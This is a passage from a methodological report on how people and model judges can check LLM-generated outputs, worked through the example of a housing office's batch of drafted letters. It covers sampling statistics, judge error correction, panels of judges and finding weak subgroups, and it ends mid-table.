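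If only the growth of error mattered, even spacing would be best. Suppose each stage adds one unit of error to the stage before. A gap of d stages then contributes 1 + 2 + ... + d units, or d(d + 1)/2, so two gaps of three stages contribute 12 units, while gaps of one and five contribute 16. But if later stages take more effort to review, a long gap adds less effort when it comes later. With three reviews, lengthening the first gap by a stage delays all three, while lengthening the third gap delays only the last. If every review takes the same effort, the best gaps differ by at most one stage. If the effort rises steeply enough, all K reviews belong in the first K stages.

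In the simplest version of the model, the total is:

total = κ × (error units in the gaps before each review) + (error units after the last review) + η × (sum of the stage numbers at which reviews happen)

Here κ is the fraction of error that remains after a review, and η is the effort of reading one stage of the draft. With ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4, reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 give the lowest possible total of error and reading effort. They leave gaps of one, three and five stages, with one stage after the last review, so the total is 0.2 × (1 + 6 + 15) + 1 + 0.4 × 14 = 11.0. Evenly spaced reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 give 12.0, and reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 give 16.6.

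Luo and Ding tried several schedules on two tasks. In one, a model wrote ten paragraphs about earlier research for each of 40 scientific papers. In the other, it built ten web pages, each in ten sections. The scores run from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Research paragraphs: quality | Text read (tokens) | Web pages: quality | Sum of stage numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
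| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review schedule was better than none, and late reviews took the most reading without improving quality. The evidence for a particular spacing is weak. For the research paragraphs, all five schedules scored within 0.2 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. For the web pages, the gap between the best schedule and the evenly spaced one was smaller than the standard error of either. A language model that had the real text or the design brief played the human, and a language model gave the scores, so no people took part.

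The principle also depends on the reviewer rereading everything. If the housing office produces letters daily, Friday's sample takes no longer to read than Monday's, so under the model, checks would be spaced roughly evenly. The office still has a reason to read more in the first days, because a fault in the instructions will spoil fewer letters if the office finds it early.

### How people check intermediate results

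DocWrangler is a tool for running a series of model instructions over many documents, for example to extract the symptoms from each medical transcript and then summarise them. Users can try an instruction on ten documents first, see the output of every step in a table and open the prompt behind any row. Small charts above the columns show how often each value occurs. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes how ten people thought aloud while using it in one-hour sessions, and adds logs of more than 1,500 runs from a public version.

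Seven of the ten built one step at a time and inspected its output before adding the next. The other three set up both extraction and summary before they looked at any output. Nobody read through the documents before writing their first instruction.

Six participants made output easier to check by turning open questions into categories. One wanted to know how much patients trusted their doctors and began with a written summary for each patient. The summaries would have taken too long to read, so the participant added a true-or-false column. The model answered "true" for every patient, so the participant switched to a five-point scale, which showed some variation. Another participant had the model label each logical fallacy in political debates by type, and could then see that the model was better at some types than others.

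A chart can show that something is wrong, but individual answers can still be wrong when the chart looks reasonable. Counts are more useful when they can be compared with something. If 3,000 of the office's case records list outstanding documents but only 2,900 letters ask for any, at least 100 letters omit a needed request. The office can find them by matching the two lists, without reading all 10,000 letters.

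Looking at each step also helped participants see where a fault came from. Two found that the summarising step had merged knee pain and back pain into "pain", although the extraction step had kept them separate. They replaced the summarising step with code that counted symptoms.

They still needed the source documents. In one case the model listed muscle aches as a patient's symptom when only the doctor had mentioned them, in a question. A keyword search would have seemed to confirm the symptom. In another, the transcript itself gave a dose as "200g" instead of "200mg", and the model copied it. Comparing the output with the transcript would not reveal that error, just as comparing a letter with its case record cannot reveal a mistake in the record.

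One participant considered writing an automatic check but realised they would first have to read many outputs to decide what to look for, and do so again after every change to the pipeline. This is another example of criteria drift, here from a user's point of view. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* did not measure how many errors participants missed. All ten had used language models before, and three-quarters of the pipelines in the public logs had at most two steps.

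### What a clean sample can show

Ten documents are often enough to tell whether an instruction works at all, but too few to reliably detect a defect that affects 3% of a batch. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the housing letters, picked at random, and finds no defects. If a share p of all the letters is defective, the chance that all 100 are good is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 37% when p is 1%, so a clean sample would be no surprise, but only 0.6% when p is 5%.

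The usual convention is to rule out any defect rate that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For a sample of n letters, the highest rate that remains possible satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 letters this is 2.95%. When p is small, it is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. It follows from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials, where seeing no side effects in a few patients can make a treatment look safer than it is.

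A clean sample of 100 could therefore still come from a batch with almost 300 defective letters in 10,000. The housing batch has 284, and about one in 18 random samples of 100 from it would be clean. To lower the limit on the defect rate to 1%, the reviewer would have to read 299 letters without finding a defect, which would take about 15 hours at three minutes a letter. A clean sample of ten documents, the number DocWrangler users tried first, rules out only defect rates above 26%.

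The number of outputs a person should check hardly depends on the size of the batch, as long as the sample is a small part of it. If a sample of 100 letters contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is nearly the same for a batch of 10,000 as for a batch of a million. Checking a fixed share, such as 1%, therefore means reading far too many letters from large batches and far too few from small ones.

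The limit also holds only if the reviewer recognises every defect. If the reviewer misses a quarter of the defective letters, the limit after finding none in 100 rises from 3% to about 4%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

When the reviewer does find defects, the same reasoning gives a range for the defect rate. At the upper end of the range, only 2.5% of samples would contain that number of defects or fewer, and at the lower end, only 2.5% would contain that number or more. This range is called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The table shows it for three samples in which 3% of the letters are defective.

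| Defects found | 95% interval for the defect rate | Defective letters in 10,000 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 60 to 850 | 5 hours |
| 9 in 300 | 1.4% to 5.6% | 140 to 560 | 15 hours |
| 30 in 1,000 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 200 to 430 | 50 hours |

Reading ten times as many outputs narrows the interval by a factor of between three and four. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the decision. If the office would hold back the batch for any defect rate above 1%, nine defects in 300 outputs are enough to decide, because the whole interval is above 1%.

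### How a random sample can miss a weak group

Three per cent of the housing letters belong to the language group in which 30% are defective, so a randomly chosen letter has a 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9%, chance of being a defective one from this group. A random sample of 100 letters has a 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40%, chance of including none of these. A reviewer would need to see at least two before suspecting a pattern, and the chance of that is only about 23%.

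Twenty letters drawn from the group itself would be far more informative. The chance that all 20 are good is less than 0.1% (below 0.7²⁰). On average six would be defective, which gives an interval of 12% to 54% for the group's defect rate. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is about four times the rate for the whole batch. The office could read 20 letters in each of ten languages in ten hours.

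A clean sample from a small group is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule of three also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about drug trials, where people may want separate limits for each age group or sex. If 20 letters in one language are all clean, the exact upper limit on that language's defect rate is 14%. Even if one in ten letters in that language were defective, a sample of 20 would contain no defects about 12% of the time.

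Dividing a batch into groups and sampling from each is called stratified sampling. It helps check a small group only if that group gets more than its proportional share of the sample. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which had a model label uses of the verb "consider" in historical texts, recommends samples that match the make-up of the collection by decade and genre, which is a good way to estimate overall accuracy. In the housing office, however, a matching sample of 100 would include only three letters from the weak language group, and there would be a 34% chance that all three were good.

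The office therefore has to oversample small groups on purpose, and it can do this only for groups it has already thought of. It also has to correct for the oversampling when it calculates an overall rate. Suppose it reads 100 letters from the weak group and 100 from the other 9,700, and finds 30 and 2 defective ones. The raw rate is 32 in 200, or 16%, although the true rate is 2.84%. To correct it, the office multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of the batch:

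0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 2% = 0.9% + 1.94% = 2.84%

Put another way, each letter read from the weak group stands for three letters, and each letter read from the rest stands for 97. This gives 90 + 194 = 284 defective letters.

The corrected average depends mostly on the two defects among 100 ordinary letters, so its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 200 letters chosen at random from the whole batch. However, the office learns much more about the weak group. That seems worth the loss of precision if it wants to find faults, but less so if it only needs an overall rate for an annual report.

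The same caution applies to published accuracy figures. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested a model that labels psychological risk factors in chatbot answers. Because the risk factors are rare, the researchers chose a balanced set of cases for a person to label. The model agreed with that person on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but the researchers state that this figure does not describe the model's accuracy across all answers.

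### Selecting by risk and by uncertainty

In risk-based selection, a reviewer reads the outputs that could do the most harm if they were wrong. *MedSWFlow* (2026), a system that drafts care plans for medical social workers, requires human review of every plan and recommends that a supervisor also review some of them, such as those involving suicide, abuse, neglect or disputes about consent. The housing office might decide to read every letter that threatens eviction. If there are 200, this takes ten hours and leaves no sampling error for those letters. But the office learns nothing about the rest, and the model may get other kinds of letters wrong more often.

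Uncertainty-based selection instead means checking the outputs that the model seems likely to have gotten wrong. One simple way to find them is to run the same case several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4, now an old model, label each text at least seven times in 27 social science tasks. It gave the same label every time for 85.1% of the texts, and its accuracy on these was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the others.

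They suggest that researchers manually review the inconsistent cases, which make up about 15% of the texts. If overall accuracy was about 85%, as it was on average across the tasks, this review would miss roughly two-thirds of the wrong labels, because GPT-4 was perfectly consistent on those texts. It would also miss any error a model makes every time, such as leaving out the right of appeal in one language.

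For the housing letters, repeated runs are most useful at the extraction step, where code can compare the results. If three runs on the same record give two different deadlines, a person should check them. Comparing three whole letters is harder because harmless differences in wording would cause many false alarms.

Neither method can replace a random sample, which can reveal faults nobody expected. In 15 hours, the office could read 150 letters chosen at random, another 20 from each of its five smallest language groups, and the 50 it considers riskiest or least certain. It should calculate the overall defect rate from the random letters alone, unless it knows each letter's chance of selection and can weight the rest accordingly. If the random letters were all clean, the upper limit on the defect rate would be 2%.

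### Sample sizes in research on model labelling

Researchers who use models to label large collections of text also have to decide how many texts a person should check. Pangakis and colleagues recommend that at least two subject experts label between 250 and 1,250 random texts for each new task, and many more if fewer than 1% belong to the category of interest. They found that good performance on one task did not carry over to another. In nine of their 27 tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the relevant texts or was wrong about more than half of the texts it picked out.

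*A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* instead starts from the precision that the researcher wants, typically a margin of one percentage point either way. The standard formula for a 95% interval is:

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01²

A correction for the size of the batch, N, then reduces the number slightly: n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). With the true rate of 2.84%, the housing office would need to read about 960 of its 10,000 letters, which would take 48 hours. In practice it wouldn't know the true rate and would have to use a guess from the pilot.

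Other recommended sample sizes are lower because they serve different purposes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether a model agrees with a group of human annotators well enough to replace them, and finds that its stricter setting typically needs 100 to 150 texts. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025) describes a public-sector project that checked model labels on 200 records. Its experts worked independently and without seeing the model's answers, so the answers could not influence them.

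*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used 1,000 random posts out of about 98,000 and cites simulations in which labelling about 1% was enough, provided that the human labellers agreed well with each other. The sample is respectable because it contains 1,000 posts, not because it covers about 1% of the total. One per cent of the housing batch would be only 100 letters, with all the weaknesses described above.

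A random sample is a poor way to find a small weak group. With 250 random housing letters, the lower end of the range that Pangakis and colleagues recommend, there is still about a 10% chance of seeing no defective letter from the language group of 300.

When defects are rare, testing an automatic checker also takes a lot of reading. Suppose the office wants to measure a checker's miss rate to within ten percentage points, and the true rate is about 25%. It needs roughly 72 letters that people have already found to be defective. Reviewers would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen letters to find that many, which would take more than 120 hours. They could find 72 in about 240 letters from the weak language group, but they would learn only how well the checker catches that group's defects.

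## Can a second model do part of the checking?

A model judge is a language model instructed to grade outputs against criteria. For each housing letter, the office would send the judge a criterion, the letter and the case record, and ask for a verdict. The verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two letters, and the office can also ask for a reason. The judge needs the case record to detect omissions, as a person would.

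Suppose a judge catches 80% of defective letters and falsely flags 5% of good ones. In the housing batch, it would flag 227 defective letters and 486 good ones, 713 in total. Using these flags to choose what a person reads would cut the reading time from 500 hours to 36. About one in three of the flagged letters would be defective, compared with one in 35 in a random sample. Someone should still sample the 9,287 unflagged letters, because 57 of them would be defective.

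The same verdicts are much less useful for estimating the defect rate. The judge flags 7.1% of the letters, two and a half times the true rate of 2.84%.

### Checking the judge against human grades

To validate a judge, people grade a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts, and the office then compares the two. It should calculate the miss rate and the false rejection rate separately, because overall agreement says very little when defects are rare. A judge that passed every letter would agree with people more often than the useful judge above:

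| | Passes every letter | Catches 80%, falsely flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 5% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance if the person and the judge gave their verdicts independently, each failing letters at their usual rate:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

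People fail 2.84% of the letters and the judge fails 7.13%. By chance, both would fail a letter 0.20% of the time and both would pass it 90.23% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.43%. Observed agreement is 94.57%, which gives κ = (0.9457 − 0.9043) / (1 − 0.9043), or about 0.43.

Kappa is zero for a judge that passes everything, but it still combines misses and false rejections in one number. It also depends on how common defects are. If half the letters were defective, the judge that checked them would have a kappa of 0.75 with the same error rates.

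Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, compared models' ratings of news summaries with ratings by developers of summarisation systems. The developers rated 7.1% of the summaries as poor in fluency. GPT-4, now an old model, missed 57% of these. It agreed with the developers on about 93% of all the summaries, but passing every summary would have given about the same agreement.

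Two judges can also be equally accurate but differ in the kind of error they make more often. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had models judge 32 edited transcripts of AI agents at work, half of which contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 correctly. Opus missed five violations and falsely flagged one acceptable transcript, while Gemini missed two and falsely flagged four. The samples are too small to rank the models, but an office mainly worried about missed defects would want to know which error its judge makes more often.

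A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the sample used to test it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score, which combines the share of such claims it found with the share of its flags that were right, was 0.67 on a sample with extra difficult cases and 0.92 on a balanced one. A sample of hard cases can help show how a judge fails, but it can't give its error rates for the whole batch. Crayton's reference labels came from another model, so neither score measures agreement with people.

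The office could grade 200 flagged letters and 400 unflagged ones, then weight the results by the size of each group. Grading the flagged letters would show how many flags are false. The estimate of the miss rate would be rough, because the unflagged sample would contain only two or three defects, each representing 23 letters in the batch.

### Correcting a judge's raw count

If the office knows the judge's error rates, it can work back from the share of outputs flagged to the share that are defective. Let p be the true defect rate, c the share of defective outputs the judge catches, f the share of good outputs it falsely flags, and r the share of all outputs it flags. The flagged outputs are either defects it caught or good outputs it flagged by mistake:

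r = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = p × (c − f), so:

p = (r − f) / (c − f)

If a judge flags 10% of outputs, catches 80% of defects and falsely flags 5% of good outputs, the estimated defect rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. At that rate, about 67 of every 1,000 outputs are defective. The judge catches about 54 of these and falsely flags about 47 of the other 933, for a total of about 100 flags, which matches the 10% flag rate.

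This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge grades a large set of outputs and people grade a small set from which the office estimates c and f. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human grades. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, a 95% interval around the raw count almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

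When defects are rare, a small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot. The housing judge flags 7.13% of the letters, so the formula gives the correct rate of 2.84% if f is 5%. If the office had measured f as 4%, it would get 4.1%, and if it had measured 6%, it would get 1.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly finds that false positives cause most of the error in a model's raw count when violations are rare.

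Such errors in f are quite likely, because an estimate of f based on 300 good letters has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Even if the office knew everything else exactly, the corrected defect rate would then have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Simply counting the defects in 300 random letters would give a standard error of about 1.0 points.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when the correction saves human grading. They had eight models judge one another's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The corrected count would have needed fewer human grades than a plain random sample in only six pairs. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but the correction would have needed four times as many human grades as the plain sample.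 On a second test, with images, no pair would have saved any human grading. If anything, these figures understate the human grading needed with a judge, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

By the same formula, the housing judge would need about three times as many human grades as a random sample. The judge would start to reduce human grading only if its false rejection rate fell to about 1.5%. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges of chatbot answers beat human grading alone, although a judge did on an easier test. An office should probably read a random sample to estimate its overall defect rate, and use the judge to find defective letters.

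### When the judge's errors differ between cohorts

The formula treats every extra flag as a sign of more defects. If the judge is worse at reading one language, or harsher on it, the formula will turn that difference into a false defect rate. Suppose the office applies its overall rates (80% caught, 5% falsely flagged) to two cohorts in which the judge actually behaves differently:

| Cohort | True defect rate | Defects caught | Good letters falsely flagged | Letters flagged | "Corrected" rate |
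|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 30% | 20% | 5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Language B | 2% | 80% | 15% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The office would conclude that language B had the more serious problem.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal in real data. Two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The correction made the results worse because it divides by c − f, the difference between the judge's two rates, which magnifies any error in the numerator when that difference is small.

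Measuring error rates separately for each cohort removes this bias but requires many more human grades. With separate rates, Fiedler's interval for one judge ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Crayton's scorer falsely flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on how the user had phrased a follow-up, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the spread. A separate correction for each phrasing was also too uncertain to use.

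The judge's error rates can also change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that a new version of an AI system may solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, so the same judge will wrongly reject more of its correct solutions. The housing office should therefore measure its judge's errors again after changing the model or the instructions that produce the letters.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human grades

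Prediction-powered inference starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the draw. The office has people grade a random sample and runs the judge on the whole batch. If the sample happens to contain more flagged letters than the batch does, it probably contains too many defects as well, so the estimate should come down a little:

estimate = defect rate found by people in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the batch − flag rate in the sample)

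Suppose people find nine defects in 300 letters, or 3.0%, and the judge flags 8.0% of the same letters but 7.1% of the batch. The original method sets λ to 1, so the estimate is 3.0 + 7.1 − 8.0 = 2.1%. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For the housing judge that λ is about 0.31, and the estimate is 2.7%.

The precision of the estimate depends on λ. For a sample of 300, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points with human grades alone, 1.3 with λ = 1 and about 0.84 with λ = 0.31. The last is as precise as reading about 390 letters without a judge. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human grades alone. In Fiedler's biology test, this method put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14 to 15 points.

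The graded letters have to be a random sample of the batch. Lee and colleagues show that the original method becomes biased if the human-graded set has a different defect rate from the batch, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Choi and colleagues warn that λ is uncertain when there are few human grades.

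*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this kind of correction can cut the number of human grades needed by at most half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Do judges respond to what they read?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model would change its verdict when they reversed the meaning of a criterion. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. They had another model rewrite each criterion to ask for the opposite, then checked the rewrites by hand. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's. In 82.4% and 64.7% of cases, respectively, it found that the answer violated both the criterion and its opposite.

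Some of those double failures may be correct. If one criterion requires an answer to recommend a vaccine and its opposite requires it to advise against the vaccine, an answer that never mentions vaccines violates both. In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge correctly identified which was which in 37.7% of 493 pairs and reversed them in 17.8%. This is stronger evidence of judge error, although a small model wrote the answers and may not always have produced the intended contrast. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The housing office could run a similar test with little effort by changing the deadline in 20 good letters and checking whether its judge detects the change.

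Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built a free tool that runs several tests of this kind. Some tests change an answer so that the judge's verdict should change, while others alter only the layout, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. The tool also submits identical copies to check whether the judge is consistent. The researchers tried four judges on four benchmarks of 10 to 16 items each, and none was reliable throughout. When the verdict should have changed, the judges gave the correct one on average only 50% of the time on a benchmark of national security risks and 63% on one of harmful content.

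The evidence is mixed for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of layout harm the judges' performance more than changes of wording. On student essays, the judges gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% after paraphrasing, but only 38% of the time on identical copies, so much of the apparent effect of layout may be ordinary inconsistency. On the national security test, paraphrasing did more harm than layout changes.

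A judge can also become too strict. Many AI systems now deliver their work with a procedural trace, an account of the steps and checks they claim to have carried out. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traces make model judges too ready to accept the work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, with customer reviews as evidence. In each of the 19 tasks, one version of the recommendation was right and another broke exactly one criterion, and the judges were always shown a review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied only the trace, from none to a long one that claimed to have verified the criterion at issue, and whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name.

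Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the trace. But when the reviews didn't include restaurant names, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. For the worst model, a version of Qwen3, the longest trace raised the rate of wrong rejections from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

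In about 60% of the false rejections, the overseer explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants eliminated that explanation and cut the Qwen model's false rejection rate with the longest trace to 65%, but the rate without a trace was only 25%. The Qwen model's confidence scores were little help in spotting these errors, since they averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

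Half of the recommendations in this experiment were wrong, but almost all of the housing letters are good. In a batch like that, a false rejection rate of 60% would send back more than 5,800 good letters. The office should therefore give its judge the letter and the labelled facts from the case record, and leave out the writing model's account of how carefully it worked. The experiment doesn't show how a trace would affect the judge if the evidence of an error were hard to find.

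### Panels of judges

If different models make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel some of them out. Three judges that were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would give the right majority verdict 90% of the time. Li and colleagues found that a panel of three strong models did slightly better on coherence than its best member, with an F1 score of 0.76 against 0.74. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member, at 0.63 against 0.70.

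The errors of language models are far from independent. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

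9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more similar judges can't raise the effective number of independent judges above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

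This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the answers. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so an office that didn't know which judge to trust would still have gained from using the panel. With enough human grades, the office could work out which judge to trust. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) goes further and trains a separate program on experts' scores to predict which judge will be reliable on each item.

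A panel can also help people choose which letters to read, since the ones the judges disagree on deserve a look. People also need to sample the unanimous cases, because when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

### People choose the facts and a model looks for them

The office can list what a letter must contain and have a model look for each item, instead of asking it to judge whether the letter is good. Researchers who evaluate search systems call such items nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces the method to a 2003 question-answering competition, where assessors first wrote down the facts a good answer should contain and then checked each answer for them. Matching takes a lot of time because the same fact can be worded in many ways, but a language model can now do it.

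*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work this way. An expert reads some outputs in random order, highlights important passages or writes notes, and marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model turns each point into a precise question, which the expert can edit. The tool then shows which passages in the outputs would match the question, so the expert can see whether it is too narrow or too broad before using it.

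When a model proposes the facts or the grades and a person corrects them, the person may merely approve what the model proposes. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If the office then uses such approvals to adjust the judge, it builds the judge's mistakes into its standard. Having people grade alone avoids this, but a single score for a long text is hard to give consistently.

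Dietz's safeguard is that the person always acts first and the model may not add its own criteria. This is sensible but incomplete, because the expert still approves the model's rewording of each point and could miss a change of meaning. Like rubrics learned from margin notes, the list may also miss a fact that every output leaves out. Dietz presents a prototype but reports no trial of whether people using it produce better lists or merely accept the suggested wording.

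For the housing letters, the list could come from the criteria that officers wrote before seeing any output. For each letter, the model would quote the sentences that give the decision, the deadline, each outstanding document and the right of appeal. A person can check a quoted sentence much faster than a general verdict. If the model finds no match for an item, someone has to read the letter. The office would still need human grades to find out how often the model reports a match that isn't there.

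## How is a group of cases with systematically poor output found?

Some defects in the housing office's letters are scattered and have nothing in common. One letter gives the wrong flat number, and another asks for a payslip the tenant has already sent. Finding one such defect does little to help the office find the next. Systematic defects share a cause and are likely to recur wherever that cause is present. For example, the model may write one language poorly, the software may misread dates in an old record format, or nobody may have supplied the standard appeal paragraph in the tenant's language.

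Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, general practitioners found that the summaries tended to be worse for phone calls, consultations with several people and patients who switched between languages. The cause of poor output can also lie outside the model. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English and Spanish consultations.

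A good average can hide a weak group. The overall defect rate would fall only from 2.84% to 1.94% if all 300 letters in the housing office's weak language were free of defects, and it would still be under 5% if all 300 were defective. An evaluation can also leave a group out. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of AI scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

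Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group is worth attention: the share of all errors that fall in the group, and its ratio of wrong to right outputs. The weak language group contains 90 of the 284 defective letters (32%). Its ratio is 90 to 210, or 0.43, which would narrowly miss their cut-off of 0.5 (at least one wrong output in three). That cut-off is too high for a batch in which one letter in 35 is defective, and they suggest lower ones for very accurate models and high-stakes work.

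The share of errors that is systematic varies widely. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required. For GPT-4o, only one skill passed the cut-off, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, five skills accounted for 37.6%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) found that errors were more concentrated when a small model, Qwen-7B, wrote code in a specialised language. Three simple text filters caught 51.7% of its errors, and one that looked for just three non-existent commands caught 35%. The office can therefore expect to find some groups, as well as defects that belong to none.

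### Breaking results down by known features

The simplest way to find a weak group is to divide the letters by something the office already knows about them. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. It takes four steps:

1. Before looking at any results, list the features that might plausibly cause trouble, such as language, letter type, record format, length of record and empty fields.
2. Grade letters from every group, taking extra letters from the small ones.
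3. For each group and each criterion, count the letters read and the letters that failed.
4. Test whether the differences could be due to chance, then read the failures in any group that stands out.

Counting failures by criterion can point to their cause. Suppose 80 of the 90 defective letters in the weak language lack the standard appeal paragraph, while letters in other languages nearly always include it. The office would then check for a missing translation before suspecting that the model writes the language poorly. If the failures were spread evenly over all the criteria, poor writing would be a more likely explanation.

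### False alarms and missed groups

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when a group is really no different from the rest. If the office tests 20 such groups and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The office would get one false alarm on average, so it needs a stricter limit. Two common methods start by ranking the groups by p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the group were really no different. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values among 20 languages, and the other 15 are all above 0.05:

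| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

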